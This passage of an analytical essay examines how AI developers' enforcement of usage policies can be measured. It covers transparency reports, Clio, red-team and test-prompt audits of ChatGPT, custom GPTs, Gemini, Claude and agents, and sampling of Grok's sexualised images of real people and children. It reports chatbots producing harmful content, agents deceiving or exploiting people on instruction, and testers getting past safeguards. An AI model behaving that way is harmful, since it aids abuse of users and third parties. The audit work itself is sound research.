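Anthropic's report covers May to December 2025 and includes only the features of the Claude.ai website that fall under the Act. Some of the actions it lists have little to do with what users ask for, such as an outside search provider blocking web addresses on Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic says the template is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai, which is easy to believe because the template was designed largely for hosts of public content.

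The way OpenAI fills in the template also matters. It lists warnings under suspension of the service, so anyone who takes that heading literally will think it locked out people whom it only warned. Hiding a custom chatbot and closing its maker's account counts as two actions. OpenAI sorts complaints from outsiders by what the complainant alleged, even where its reviewers found a different violation or none. It explains all this and warns that the data may not be comparable across services or years. But to calculate an enforcement rate, a reader would have to work out how many separate violations led to the actions, and would also need to know how many violations OpenAI missed, which the data don't show.

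### Figures with a denominator

Anthropic's share filing gives a figure closer to a rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke the company's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion.

Unlike the ban count, the estimate is a share of a known total. But it is a share of money, and a customer who spends heavily can break a rule in only a small part of its use. The estimate covers breaches of the commercial terms as well as the usage policy. It also includes only customers Anthropic has identified, and the company told investors the figure may change as it uncovers previously undetected activity. Anthropic had expanded its detection systems only in August and September, near the end of the period.

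The filing also shows that the money came in before Anthropic restricted or closed the accounts, and the company cautioned that finding a breach and responding to it can take time. A table of bans doesn't show whether Anthropic cut off a customer on the first day of forbidden use or after months of it. Anthropic also warned that stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue, which matters to investors and to anyone deciding how far to rely on a company's account of its own strictness.

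Another source of evidence is Clio, Anthropic's system for finding out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (2024) presents it as a way to draw useful patterns from sensitive data with several layers of privacy protection. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from the system, describes how it works. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Clio removes groups with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50. Finally, another model grades how well each summary protects privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains names or other direct identifiers.

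Clio can find violations that the classifiers missed, because it can group conversations whether or not a classifier flagged them. When Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024, it gave examples of two kinds of error that a ban count cannot show. Its classifiers had missed some forbidden content in translation requests, and they had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs.

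However, Clio was not built to produce an enforcement rate, and the privacy rules that make it acceptable also hinder measuring one. Suppose Anthropic runs it on a million conversations, and 40 of them ask for help with the same rare but serious crime. With a minimum group size of 50, that group would be left out of the results. If the million conversations were typical, the same request would occur 40,000 times in every billion. Larger runs would help with this problem, but not with groups that mix forbidden and permitted requests, such as questions about network security, where the summary omits the details a reader would need to tell them apart. Even summaries can reveal private information, as *CLIOPATRA* sets out to show, so the promise of openness without loss of privacy holds better for plain totals than for anything more informative.

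OpenAI has gone further and published estimates of prevalence, though not of rule-breaking. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of a mental-health crisis.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
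| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI acknowledged that the estimates are uncertain and said they might change materially as its methods improved. When something is this rare, a detection system that catches most of the real cases will also flag many false ones, and small changes in method can change the result a lot. The company had also admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes didn't block content it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

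Telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts doesn't break a usage policy, so these figures don't measure how often users violate one. OpenAI wanted to know whether its model responded well, which is a matter for its model behaviour policy. It estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common, but it did not say how common they had been in real use. A fall of 65% could take the failure rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI did publish absolute scores from its tests, such as 91% for conversations about suicide, but it had picked difficult cases for those tests and said that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It is also not always clear what counts as a failure, since clinicians who judged the same responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

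Even so, the exercise shows that a developer can estimate how common a rare kind of conversation is across its whole service. OpenAI could do the same for requests to write malware or plan a fraud, and it would already have records of what happened next in each case. It could use the estimate and those records to calculate an enforcement rate, which neither its transparency page nor Anthropic's includes.

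### What Meta published and what leaked

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has reported on its enforcement in this fuller way for years. Its regular reports include a prevalence metric, which estimates how often people see content that breaks a rule. Meta takes a random sample of views, each one an instance of somebody seeing a piece of content, and has reviewers label the content. The sample includes posts that no user reported and no software flagged, so the estimate includes violations that Meta missed. The first figure for hate speech on Facebook, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 to 11 views per 10,000. By mid-2021 it had fallen to about 5.

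Meta then hired the accounting firm EY to assess its reports. In 2022 EY concluded that Meta had calculated its figures for the last quarter of 2021 fairly by its own stated criteria, and that its internal controls worked. EY's assessment partly addresses the concern that a company might get its numbers wrong, but it does not show that the criteria are the right ones. No AI developer's ban count comes with a comparable assurance.

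Prevalence also doesn't measure enforcement. The share of views that contain hate speech can be low because Meta removes most of it, because Meta's ranking shows it to few people, or because few people post it. In October 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken. Facebook staff had estimated in March 2021 that the company's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech, and an engineer had estimated 2% in 2019. The figure of about 5% that Tonneau and colleagues cite comes from these documents. It is lower than the 20% of hateful tweets that they found missing from Twitter, although a share of views and a share of posts are not strictly comparable.

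Facebook was telling the public at the time that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found about 97% before any user reported it. Both numbers can be right. Suppose people post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 40, of which its software found 39 before any user reported them. The software then found 97.5% of what the company removed, while 96% of the hate speech stayed up. A reader who saw only the first percentage could think the company had removed most of the hate speech.

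Facebook objected that the leaked estimates covered only automated removal and left out its other steps, such as showing hateful posts to fewer people. It argued that prevalence was the better metric because it reflects what users see. Like X's point about views, this is a reasonable defence of a social network, but it works less well for a chatbot. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, only that person sees the answer, and the harm depends on whether they get the help.

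The leaked estimates were also company records. Much as this view would predict, Facebook's staff had estimated how much hate speech the software removed, but the company published other figures. EY's assessment would not have revealed the estimates, because it covered only the numbers that Meta had decided to report.

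## The view that test prompts are enough

In a test-prompt audit, outsiders open an account, ask the system for things the usage policy forbids and judge the replies. They can do this without waiting for the company to publish the relevant figures. On this view, the replies show well enough whether a developer applies its rules.

Test prompts have large practical advantages. Auditors need no permission from the developer, and they read nobody's private conversations because they write the users' half. They can also repeat a test exactly. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers at Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on media, put a set of prompts to ChatGPT in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI launched a teen mode on 18 August, they ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Real conversations don't allow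 such a clean comparison, since users change what they ask from month to month.

Test prompts also fill a gap in audits of social media. Tonneau and colleagues could not see the tweets that Twitter's filters had stopped before anyone read them, but auditors who send their own messages know which ones the filters stopped. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, did this on Twitch, a live-streaming site whose AutoMod tool screens chat messages. They set up their own channels, away from other users, and sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through the chat. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, AutoMod stopped all of them, so it seems to depend heavily on particular words. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or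 encourage people, which Twitch's guidelines allow. Both percentages are the worst results, not averages. A count of removed messages would not have revealed either problem.

The method is even better suited to chatbots than to live chat, because much of chatbot enforcement consists of refusals, which a tester sees within seconds.

### 782 custom chatbots

OpenAI lets users configure their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and publish them in its GPT Store. OpenAI reviews each one before publication, partly with software and partly by hand. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the published bots followed OpenAI's rules.

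The researchers picked three of OpenAI's rules: no GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", no compromising other people's privacy, and no academic dishonesty. For each rule, they searched the store for a few keywords, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". Their software collected 821 bots in under 25 minutes, and 782 remained after they dropped those that had no description or produced technical errors.

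The researchers sent each bot five prompts that asked directly for something forbidden. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the prompts to fit each bot's title and description. OpenAI offered no API for custom GPTs, so the researchers automated the ordinary website, which allowed 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, one account needs about ten days to send all 3,910 prompts.

GPT-4o also served as the LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a reply breaks a rule. Because OpenAI's rules are short, the researchers gave the judge a longer list of criteria for each one. One researcher then labelled 40 replies without seeing the judge's decisions, and the judge matched 39 of those labels, an accuracy of 97.5%. That is a good result, but the test was small, so the true error rate could still be as high as 13%. The researchers had also written less direct prompts, but left them out of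 the main study, partly because three researchers had labelled a trial set of the replies and agreed hardly more often than chance.

The judge found at least one violation in 459 of the 782 bots (58.7%). The rate was 98.0% for romantic bots, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Popular bots broke the rules about as often as obscure ones. The whole evaluation cost $10.06 in model fees, or just over a cent per bot, while Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of a human reviewer's time costs about $1.25.

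The 58.7% depends heavily on the search terms. A search that returned only cybersecurity bots would have given 7.4%, and one that returned only romantic bots 98%. The figure also counts a bot as failing if any one of its five replies is forbidden, so the 459 failing bots could have produced anywhere from 459 forbidden replies out of 3,910 (12%) to 2,295 (59%). This rule magnifies the judge's mistakes, since one wrong verdict is enough to fail a bot. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1.5% of harmless replies, that alone would produce a failure rate of about 7.4%, so the cybersecurity result may include few real violations or none.

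The romantic result is the most convincing. A bot presented as a girlfriend breaks the rule even if nobody talks to it, so a tester can establish the violation without knowing anything about real users. The academic result is weaker. One of the most popular bots, which its maker advertised for searching and summarising documents, failed because it wrote a university-level essay on request. As with the *Hamlet* essay, a tester can't tell from the reply whether anyone will hand it in.

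The researchers also put the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 and then on GPT-4o. They could do this for 688 of the bots. GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom bot in 93.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 92.7%. Where GPT-4 and the bot differed, the bot was usually worse, with 34 bots failing where GPT-4 passed and 14 passing where GPT-4 failed. Most of the failures therefore can't be blamed on the people who built the bots, and OpenAI could have deleted every academic bot in the store without making it much harder to get an essay. The comparison makes less sense for the romantic rule, which covers only GPTs dedicated to companionship, so ordinary ChatGPT can't break it even by replying affectionately. Some of the romantic bots also carried links to outside companion services, which the base models never produced.

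### Seven removals

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company replied that it was interested and pointed them to a public form for reporting bots one at a time, which they considered unworkable for so many. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported bots disappeared from the store, including bots that simulated romantic partners, helped students cheat or gave sexual guidance to teenagers.

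If the email covered all 459 bots, 98.5% of them were still up after two weeks. This was in effect a notice test, and it has the usual weakness that nobody knows how many bots would have gone anyway. Makers can withdraw their own bots, and the researchers could have estimated how often they do by also watching the 323 bots that passed. Two weeks is also short, given that OpenAI had asked for the reports in another form. Still, OpenAI had the evidence and left nearly all of the bots up, which suggests that detection was not its only problem.

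OpenAI can still restrict published GPTs, but it has since retired GPT-4 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the 58.7% figure comes from a store that ran on older models.

### The website and the developer interface

A chatbot's public website and its API can give different answers to the same request. In *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Steel, Owen and Bridgman of McGill University compared the two for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They tested Meta AI only through its website because it had no public API at the time. They ran 420 multi-turn conversations in English and French, in which they pressed the chatbots for content in six categories of harm from a Canadian online-safety bill.

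In 145 of the conversations (35%), the system ended up producing the harmful content in full. The average hides enormous differences:

| System | Developer interface | Website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | Refused reliably |
| Meta AI | None available | 5% |

Meta AI did well because a classifier blocked requests before the model could answer. ChatGPT's website also looked safer than its API, but the two ran different models. The website mostly used a smaller model and sometimes a stronger one, so Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the added safeguards explained the difference. Anyone who tests only the API, which is easier to automate, could therefore misjudge what the public gets. Testing only the website could also mislead, because businesses that build on the API don't get the website's filters.

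Language made a difference for only one system, Gemini's API, which complied in 77% of the English attempts and 47% of the French ones. The audit had about 60 conversations per system, half in each language, so its smaller differences could easily be due to chance, though the gap between Claude and Gemini is unlikely to be.

Steel and colleagues judged the replies by the categories in the bill, not by each company's usage policy. They also did not measure how often the systems refused harmless requests. They argue that competition corrects excessive refusals because customers leave, but that no similar pressure pushes a company back towards safety. This is a sensible priority for a brief addressed to legislators, but it leaves open whether Meta AI, whose blocking they call blunt, got its 5% partly by refusing harmless requests.

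### Agents and their makers' policies

The Aithos Foundation, which evaluates how AI systems make decisions, tested agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) for *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026). It placed the agents in a simulated business where they could send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. In one scenario, an executive tells the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. In another, a customer service agent has instructions to sell a premium package and gets the chance to exploit an elderly customer's confusion.

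The foundation designed the scenarios around European law, then used other models to judge whether each agent had also broken its own maker's policy. By the judges' raw scores, violation rates ranged from 2% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine of the 16 models broke their makers' rules in most runs. A lawyer checked the verdicts on European law, but nobody could do the same for the verdicts on the makers' policies, which are often vague. Several combinations of policy and scenario were open to interpretation.

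Most of the policies bind the customer, not the model, so when an agent follows a forbidden instruction, the customer who gave it is, strictly speaking, the one who has broken the usage policy. Readers also objected that the title suggests agents broke rules on their own, when someone had told them to. But the set-up is right for studying enforcement, because it tests whether the model refuses when a customer asks for something forbidden. The 2% and 79% rates measure how often this first line of enforcement failed in ten invented situations. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies in the test with a model behaviour policy that makes real commitments, had the lowest rates. This fits the idea that a usage policy has more effect when the developer also trains the model to apply it.

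### Accounts posing as teenagers

CCDH, the campaign group behind the notice tests on X, has since tested chatbots. In its first large test of ChatGPT, published in August 2025, 53% of 1,200 replies were harmful, according to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*. In March 2026 it published a wider test with CNN. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help in 18 scenarios involving violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* adds that the accounts were set in the United States and Ireland and that the test produced more than 700 replies.

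Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its replies and Meta AI in 97%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of its replies. The differences between products are too large to be accidental, but 700 replies to 18 scenarios carry less information than 700 replies to different scenarios would. If the scenarios were unusually easy or hard to recognise as dangerous, all of the replies share that bias.

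CCDH tested ChatGPT again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of replies were harmful, rising to 82% when the testers used simple ways around the safeguards. The fall from 53% to 41% would be an improvement if both tests used the same prompts and standard of harm. Otherwise it may only reflect a change in the test. CCDH also reported that ChatGPT almost never notified parents when a simulated child seemed to be in crisis.

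The month before, OpenAI had disputed a similar finding by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, even though its testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes conversations on these accounts that lasted 15 minutes, then half an hour, then an hour. OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). OpenAI is also one of Common Sense Media's funders.

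*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) details the dispute. OpenAI checks a parent's identity before it links two accounts, which can take several hours, and says it then sends alerts within an hour. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. This doesn't fully answer OpenAI's objection, because "several hours" can be more than three. Repeating the test on accounts that had been linked for a week would have answered it.

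### What the failure rates leave out

These failure rates depend on which requests the auditors chose. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of one kind of forbidden request and 20% of another. An auditor who sends equal numbers of both will record a refusal rate of 55%. If 95% of forbidden requests from real users are of the first kind, the chatbot refuses about 87% of them. If 95% are of the second kind, it refuses about 24%. The auditor's result is the same in both cases, and sending more test prompts won't distinguish them, because test prompts don't show how often real users make each kind of request.

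Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that they wanted to find out whether a bot can produce forbidden content, not how often it does. But they also call their rates a lower bound on the prevalence of policy violations. The rates may well be a lower bound on the share of these bots that will break a rule if asked, but not on how often bots break rules in real chats with users. Most of the bots had fewer than 1,000 recorded chats, and a bot that would write malware on request has caused no violation if nobody has asked it to.

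Test prompts can make enforcement look better or worse than it is. Real users who get a refusal may rephrase the request until they succeed, which five separate prompts don't capture. But testers often push harder than an ordinary user would, as in the McGill audit.

Test-prompt audits also miss enforcement that happens after the model answers. A tester who receives a forbidden answer records a failure and moves on, but the developer's software might flag the conversation that night and the user might get a warning the next day. Anthropic and Google both reserve some enforcement actions for patterns across a whole account or project, and five prompts to one bot are unlikely to trigger them. For a developer that lets its model answer freely and relies on bans afterwards, a test-prompt audit could report almost no enforcement even if many users were banned.

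This matters less for a serious one-off request. If someone needs only one answer to carry out an attack, a ban the next day comes too late, and the refusal rate is most of what the public needs to know. It matters much more for fraud, spam or harassment, where people break the rules day after day and losing the account can stop them.

### Whether test accounts could measure warnings and bans

Auditors could keep their accounts open and wait to see whether the company acts. The tests of parental alerts come closest to this so far. A teenager who talks about self-harm isn't breaking a usage policy, so an alert isn't an enforcement action, but the process is similar because software monitors the account and the company contacts someone outside the conversation.

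The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Its testers concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. They got two alerts across 450 prompts, although psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted pointing the user to crisis support. Neither alert was repeated when the sensitive conversations continued. The testers also registered some accounts as adult accounts and told ChatGPT over many days that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen mode. Both results concern how accounts were handled rather than what ChatGPT replied, and the testers got them without OpenAI's help.

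A test of bans could use the same approach. The auditors would open a few hundred accounts, use them for ordinary tasks for some weeks, and then start sending forbidden requests at a fixed rate from a randomly chosen half. They would record every warning, restriction and suspension over the following months. The other half would be a control group, like the unreported tweets in Jiménez-Durán's experiment, and would show how many accounts the developer suspends for unrelated reasons.

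This comparison group would be essential, because hundreds of new accounts controlled by one organisation look a lot like a reseller's network. The auditors might find that fraud checks had closed most of their accounts before they sent any forbidden requests. They could instead spread the requests across the accounts of volunteers who already use the product. Those accounts would also have a real history, but the volunteers would risk losing accounts they depend on.

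Auditors can also test whether a developer responds to reports. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Dublin to report 20 harmful ChatGPT replies through OpenAI's form for European users. In two weeks they received one answer, which didn't identify the report it concerned or promise any change. ChatGPT's replies are private, which left outsiders nothing to check later, so the researchers could only count OpenAI's answers. OpenAI may have used the other 19 reports to improve its filters, but a user who had reported something dangerous would have had no way of knowing.

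Even a well-run test of bans would measure how likely a ban is for behaviour the auditors invented. To estimate an enforcement rate from that result, they would again need to know how real violators behave.

### When the rules apply to the testers

Usage policies do not automatically exempt people who break them as a test. If a researcher asks for malware, the developer may close the account, even if the researcher needs it for other work. A test of bans is meant to trigger closures, but losing accounts still makes the test hard to run and repeat. Researchers also risk lawsuits. X, for example, sued CCDH over its research.

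Criminal law rules out testing for some content. Steel and colleagues left out child sexual abuse material, one of the seven categories in the Canadian bill, because of its legal status. Auditors therefore can't use test prompts to check whether developers enforce the rule against it, which is the rule developers report on in the most detail.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers hold back because they fear suspension or legal action, and that developers should promise to protect good-faith safety research from both. Protection from lawsuits would help every kind of test-prompt audit. Protection from suspension would help audits that look only at replies, but it could ruin a test of bans. If a developer exempts accounts it knows belong to researchers, the researchers can't find out what happens to everyone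 else. The adjusted blocks that Anthropic offers some professionals cause the same problem, because an adjusted account no longer shows what an ordinary user would get.

A developer could avoid this by promising to restore the testers' accounts afterwards instead of exempting them from enforcement. Before the test, the auditors would leave a sealed list of their accounts with a third party. The developer would see the list only after the test, so its systems would treat the testers like any other customers during it.

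## The view that real interactions must be sampled

On this view, auditors have to examine real users' interactions rather than requests they wrote themselves. They can measure the prevalence of violations or the enforcement rate only from a representative sample of real interactions, and can at most make a rough guess from other evidence.

An auditor who draws conversations at random from a developer's logs can count the violations and look up what the developer did about each one, then estimate how often users break the rules and how often the developer responds. Common kinds of forbidden requests turn up often in the sample, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which ones they are. The sample also includes violations that the developer's classifiers missed.

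The sample must be random, because collecting more conversations doesn't correct for a skewed sample. If the true prevalence of violations is 1%, but people who break the rules are half as likely as others to share their chats, a collection of shared chats will show a prevalence of about 0.5%, however large it is. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from a full day of tweets.

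Klyman saw little sign in 2024 that AI developers would share figures on enforcement, and suggested three ways to collect them: asking users to donate chat logs, surveying users about their experiences, and working with the companies to get access. Klyman also wondered whether developers enforce their rules less strictly on the API than in their own chatbots, which logs donated by chatbot users can't show.

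### Grok's public images

For a few weeks around New Year 2026, outsiders could sample the output of Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because it appeared in public. Grok has its own account on X, which xAI also owns, and answers in the same thread when a user tags it in a reply. At the end of December, X launched a feature that let users edit images this way. Users began replying to photos of women, and sometimes of children, with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and the Grok account posted the results publicly.

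In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the surge in Grok's image posts to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

Making and sharing a fake intimate picture of someone used to take a special tool, a source photo and a separate place to post the result. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok combined all of this in one public exchange. That made the abuse much easier, but it also made the request, the picture and any later removal publicly visible.

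### Three estimates

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the European non-profit AI Forensics, was the first large count. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted since 25 December. Bouchaud did not filter them by content, and used Google's Gemini model to describe each one. In 53% of the images, someone wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Bouchaud does not claim that the sample represents all of Grok's output, and it excludes any images X had removed before 2 January.

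Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million Grok images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. They don't say whether the 525,000 images were chosen at random.

The campaign group CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI tool to help classify them and found that 65% were sexualised, which suggests about three million of the total were. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* defines these as photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.

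| Study | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, no content filter | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, drawn at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

Some of the gap comes from which people each figure includes. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed people who appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the images, which is close to the *Times* figure. CCDH's 65% also includes men and children, and it covers poses as well as clothing. Bouchaud's collection also stops a day after the surge began, while CCDH's covers nearly all of it. Someone would have to apply all three definitions to the same images to find out how much each difference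 contributes.

Choosing images by what they contain is a more serious problem than any of these differences. For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) collected 1,625 image requests from a single hour on 7 January. It had to search by keyword because of limits on X's interface, and it acknowledges that this biased the selection. It classified 98% of the requests about women and 66% of those about men as sexualised, or about 89% overall. The sample shows what abusers type, and CIR found that more than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording that a filter could catch. But a search for abusive phrases will mostly return abuse, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how common abuse was.

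### How certain is the figure of 23,000 children?

CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in its sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the extrapolation from that sample to 23,338 such images on X.

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on the platform. A second random draw of 20,000 would probably not contain exactly 101 such images. The count of something this rare typically varies by about its own square root, here ten, and a 95% interval extends about twice that in each direction, from about 82 to 122. Multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images on the platform. The 65% figure is based on 12,995 images, so chance affects it far less. Its margin is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either side of three million.

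These margins account only for chance variation in which images were sampled. Bouchaud, with a sample of the same size, manually reviewed the images of people who seemed to be 18 or younger and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. At that rate, the 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images, far below CCDH's range. The earlier dates and narrower definition may explain the difference, as may images that Gemini failed to flag as showing someone young. The range of 19,000 to 28,000 is right for CCDH's counting method, but another reasonable method could give a very different number.

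### What the rules said

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation or exploitation of children. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted on 2 January that Grok's images of minors apparently broke the second rule. CCDH's 101 images are therefore fairly good evidence of violations.

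The three million images are harder to judge. A picture of an adult in a bikini is not obviously pornographic, and CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes invented people as well as edited photos of real ones. The 65% therefore can't be taken as the prevalence of violations under xAI's policy. The policy has also changed since then. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, explicitly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them in a sexual context. An auditor who applied the current policy to the January images would find many more violations than one who applied the policy in force at the time.

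X's own rules for what appears on the platform were broader. In January it claimed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, but the thread offers some evidence. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. These figures cover every kind of request, including harmless questions, but they suggest that most people who asked for an edit were not editing their own photo.

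X tightened access in two steps. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ by a day), it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people who didn't pay could still edit images, and CIR found that anyone could use Grok's website without logging in. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that on 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction also applied to subscribers.

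AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from around half at the end of December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall may account for part of the drop, because it changed who was requesting images. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all afterwards. Conger and colleagues found that after the second step Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

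A spokesperson for X, quoted by TechSpot, also said that the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts, and will treat anyone who prompts Grok to make such content as if they had uploaded it. The published percentages describe images, not accounts, so they can't confirm that X punishes users. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, and looking up those accounts a few months later would have shown how many X had suspended.

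### What was still online

On 2 January, Bouchaud found most of the content still available. CCDH checked its sample of 101 images of children on 15 January, when the images were one to two and a half weeks old, and found 29 still public (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). If the sample is typical, about 6,700 of the estimated 23,000 such images were still public that day.

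X probably removed most of the other 72 itself. The Grok account had posted them, so users are less likely to have deleted them than the missing posts in the Twitter audit. CCDH's publicity can't explain the removals, because CCDH published a week after the check. But by the time of the check, Ofcom had opened an investigation and two countries had blocked Grok, so 29% is the persistence rate for some of the worst content on the platform while X was under extraordinary pressure. Engadget also reports that pictures from deleted posts could still be opened through their direct web addresses.

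Platforms seem to have removed less when they were under less pressure. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported non-consensual nude images to X. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but it quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement. Months after the January promises, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described deepfakes that were still on Grok's website and disappeared shortly after journalists asked about them.

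### A sample from after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok again between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They used ten accounts to look up Grok's public replies at random times of day, and each request returned about twenty of the latest conversations. Because this number was the same at busy and quiet times, conversations from quiet hours are somewhat overrepresented. They collected two million conversations. Grok had made an image in about 51,000 of them, and the images could still be retrieved for 50,041.

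An open model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations in which someone asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced it. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, which is 3.05% of all the conversations examined. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the rate to 2.94%. The abuse continued throughout the period. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted seemed to be private individuals, although the model often misclassified who was a public figure.

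The drop from CCDH's 65% to Fontana and colleagues' 3% doesn't measure how much X improved, because CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable sample from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about the trend. The fall in AI Forensics' figure from about half to under 10% is better evidence that the restrictions worked, because it covers the same kind of image throughout.

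The 3% is also not an enforcement rate, because Fontana and colleagues looked only at conversations in which Grok made an image, which leaves out the requests it refused. The 3% would be the same whether Grok refused nine in ten requests for such images (about 15,000 requests, and an enforcement rate of 90% from refusals alone) or one in ten (about 1,700 requests, and a rate of 10%). The refusals that Grok posted should be among the other two million conversations, so a follow-up study could count them.

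Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases in the sample, and 170 users who had asked more than once accounted for over half. This suggests that X could have prevented a substantial part of the abuse by suspending at most a few hundred accounts.

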